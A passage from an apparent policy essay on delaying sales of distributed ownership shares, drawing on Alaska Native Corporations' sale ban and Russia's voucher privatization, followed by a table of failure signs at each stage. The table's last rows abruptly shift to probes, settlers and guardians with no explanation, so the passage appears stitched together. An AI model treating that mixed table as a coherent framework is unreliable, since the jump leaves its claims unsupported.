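Alaska's 20-year ban on sales gave Congress time to notice problems. Eight years before the ban was due to end, GAO's *Information on Alaska Native Corporations* (1983) reported the results of a survey answered by 142 of the 182 corporations. For the previous financial year, 63 reported a profit and 44 a loss. The survey also included a question about whether Congress should change the date when sales could begin, and Congress eventually changed it. Russia's vouchers expired less than two years after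 the government began distributing them, which left little time to change course.

Extending a ban is much easier than reversing sales, because reversing them means taking property from buyers who followed the rules. A founding body could publish figures on ownership, prices and leases every year, and decide in advance which results would stop further sales.

| Stage | Signs of failure | What people can still change |
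|---|---|---|
| Before anyone receives a share | People sign away future claims, or powerful owners rush to take more | Who gets a share, its size and whether they can sell it |
| While sales are banned | Leases get longer, a few managers control most votes, or shares lose their value | The length of the ban, the limits on leases and the managers |
| After sales begin | Sellers accept far less than informed buyers would pay, or the largest owners' share keeps growing | Future sales, taxes and the parts not yet released |
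| After probes leave | Settlers refuse inspections, or distant records disagree about who owns what | Rules that the guardians can update, and places that no probe has reached |
| After the last release | Owners can block any tax or change in the law | Only what the owners or the guardians will allow |
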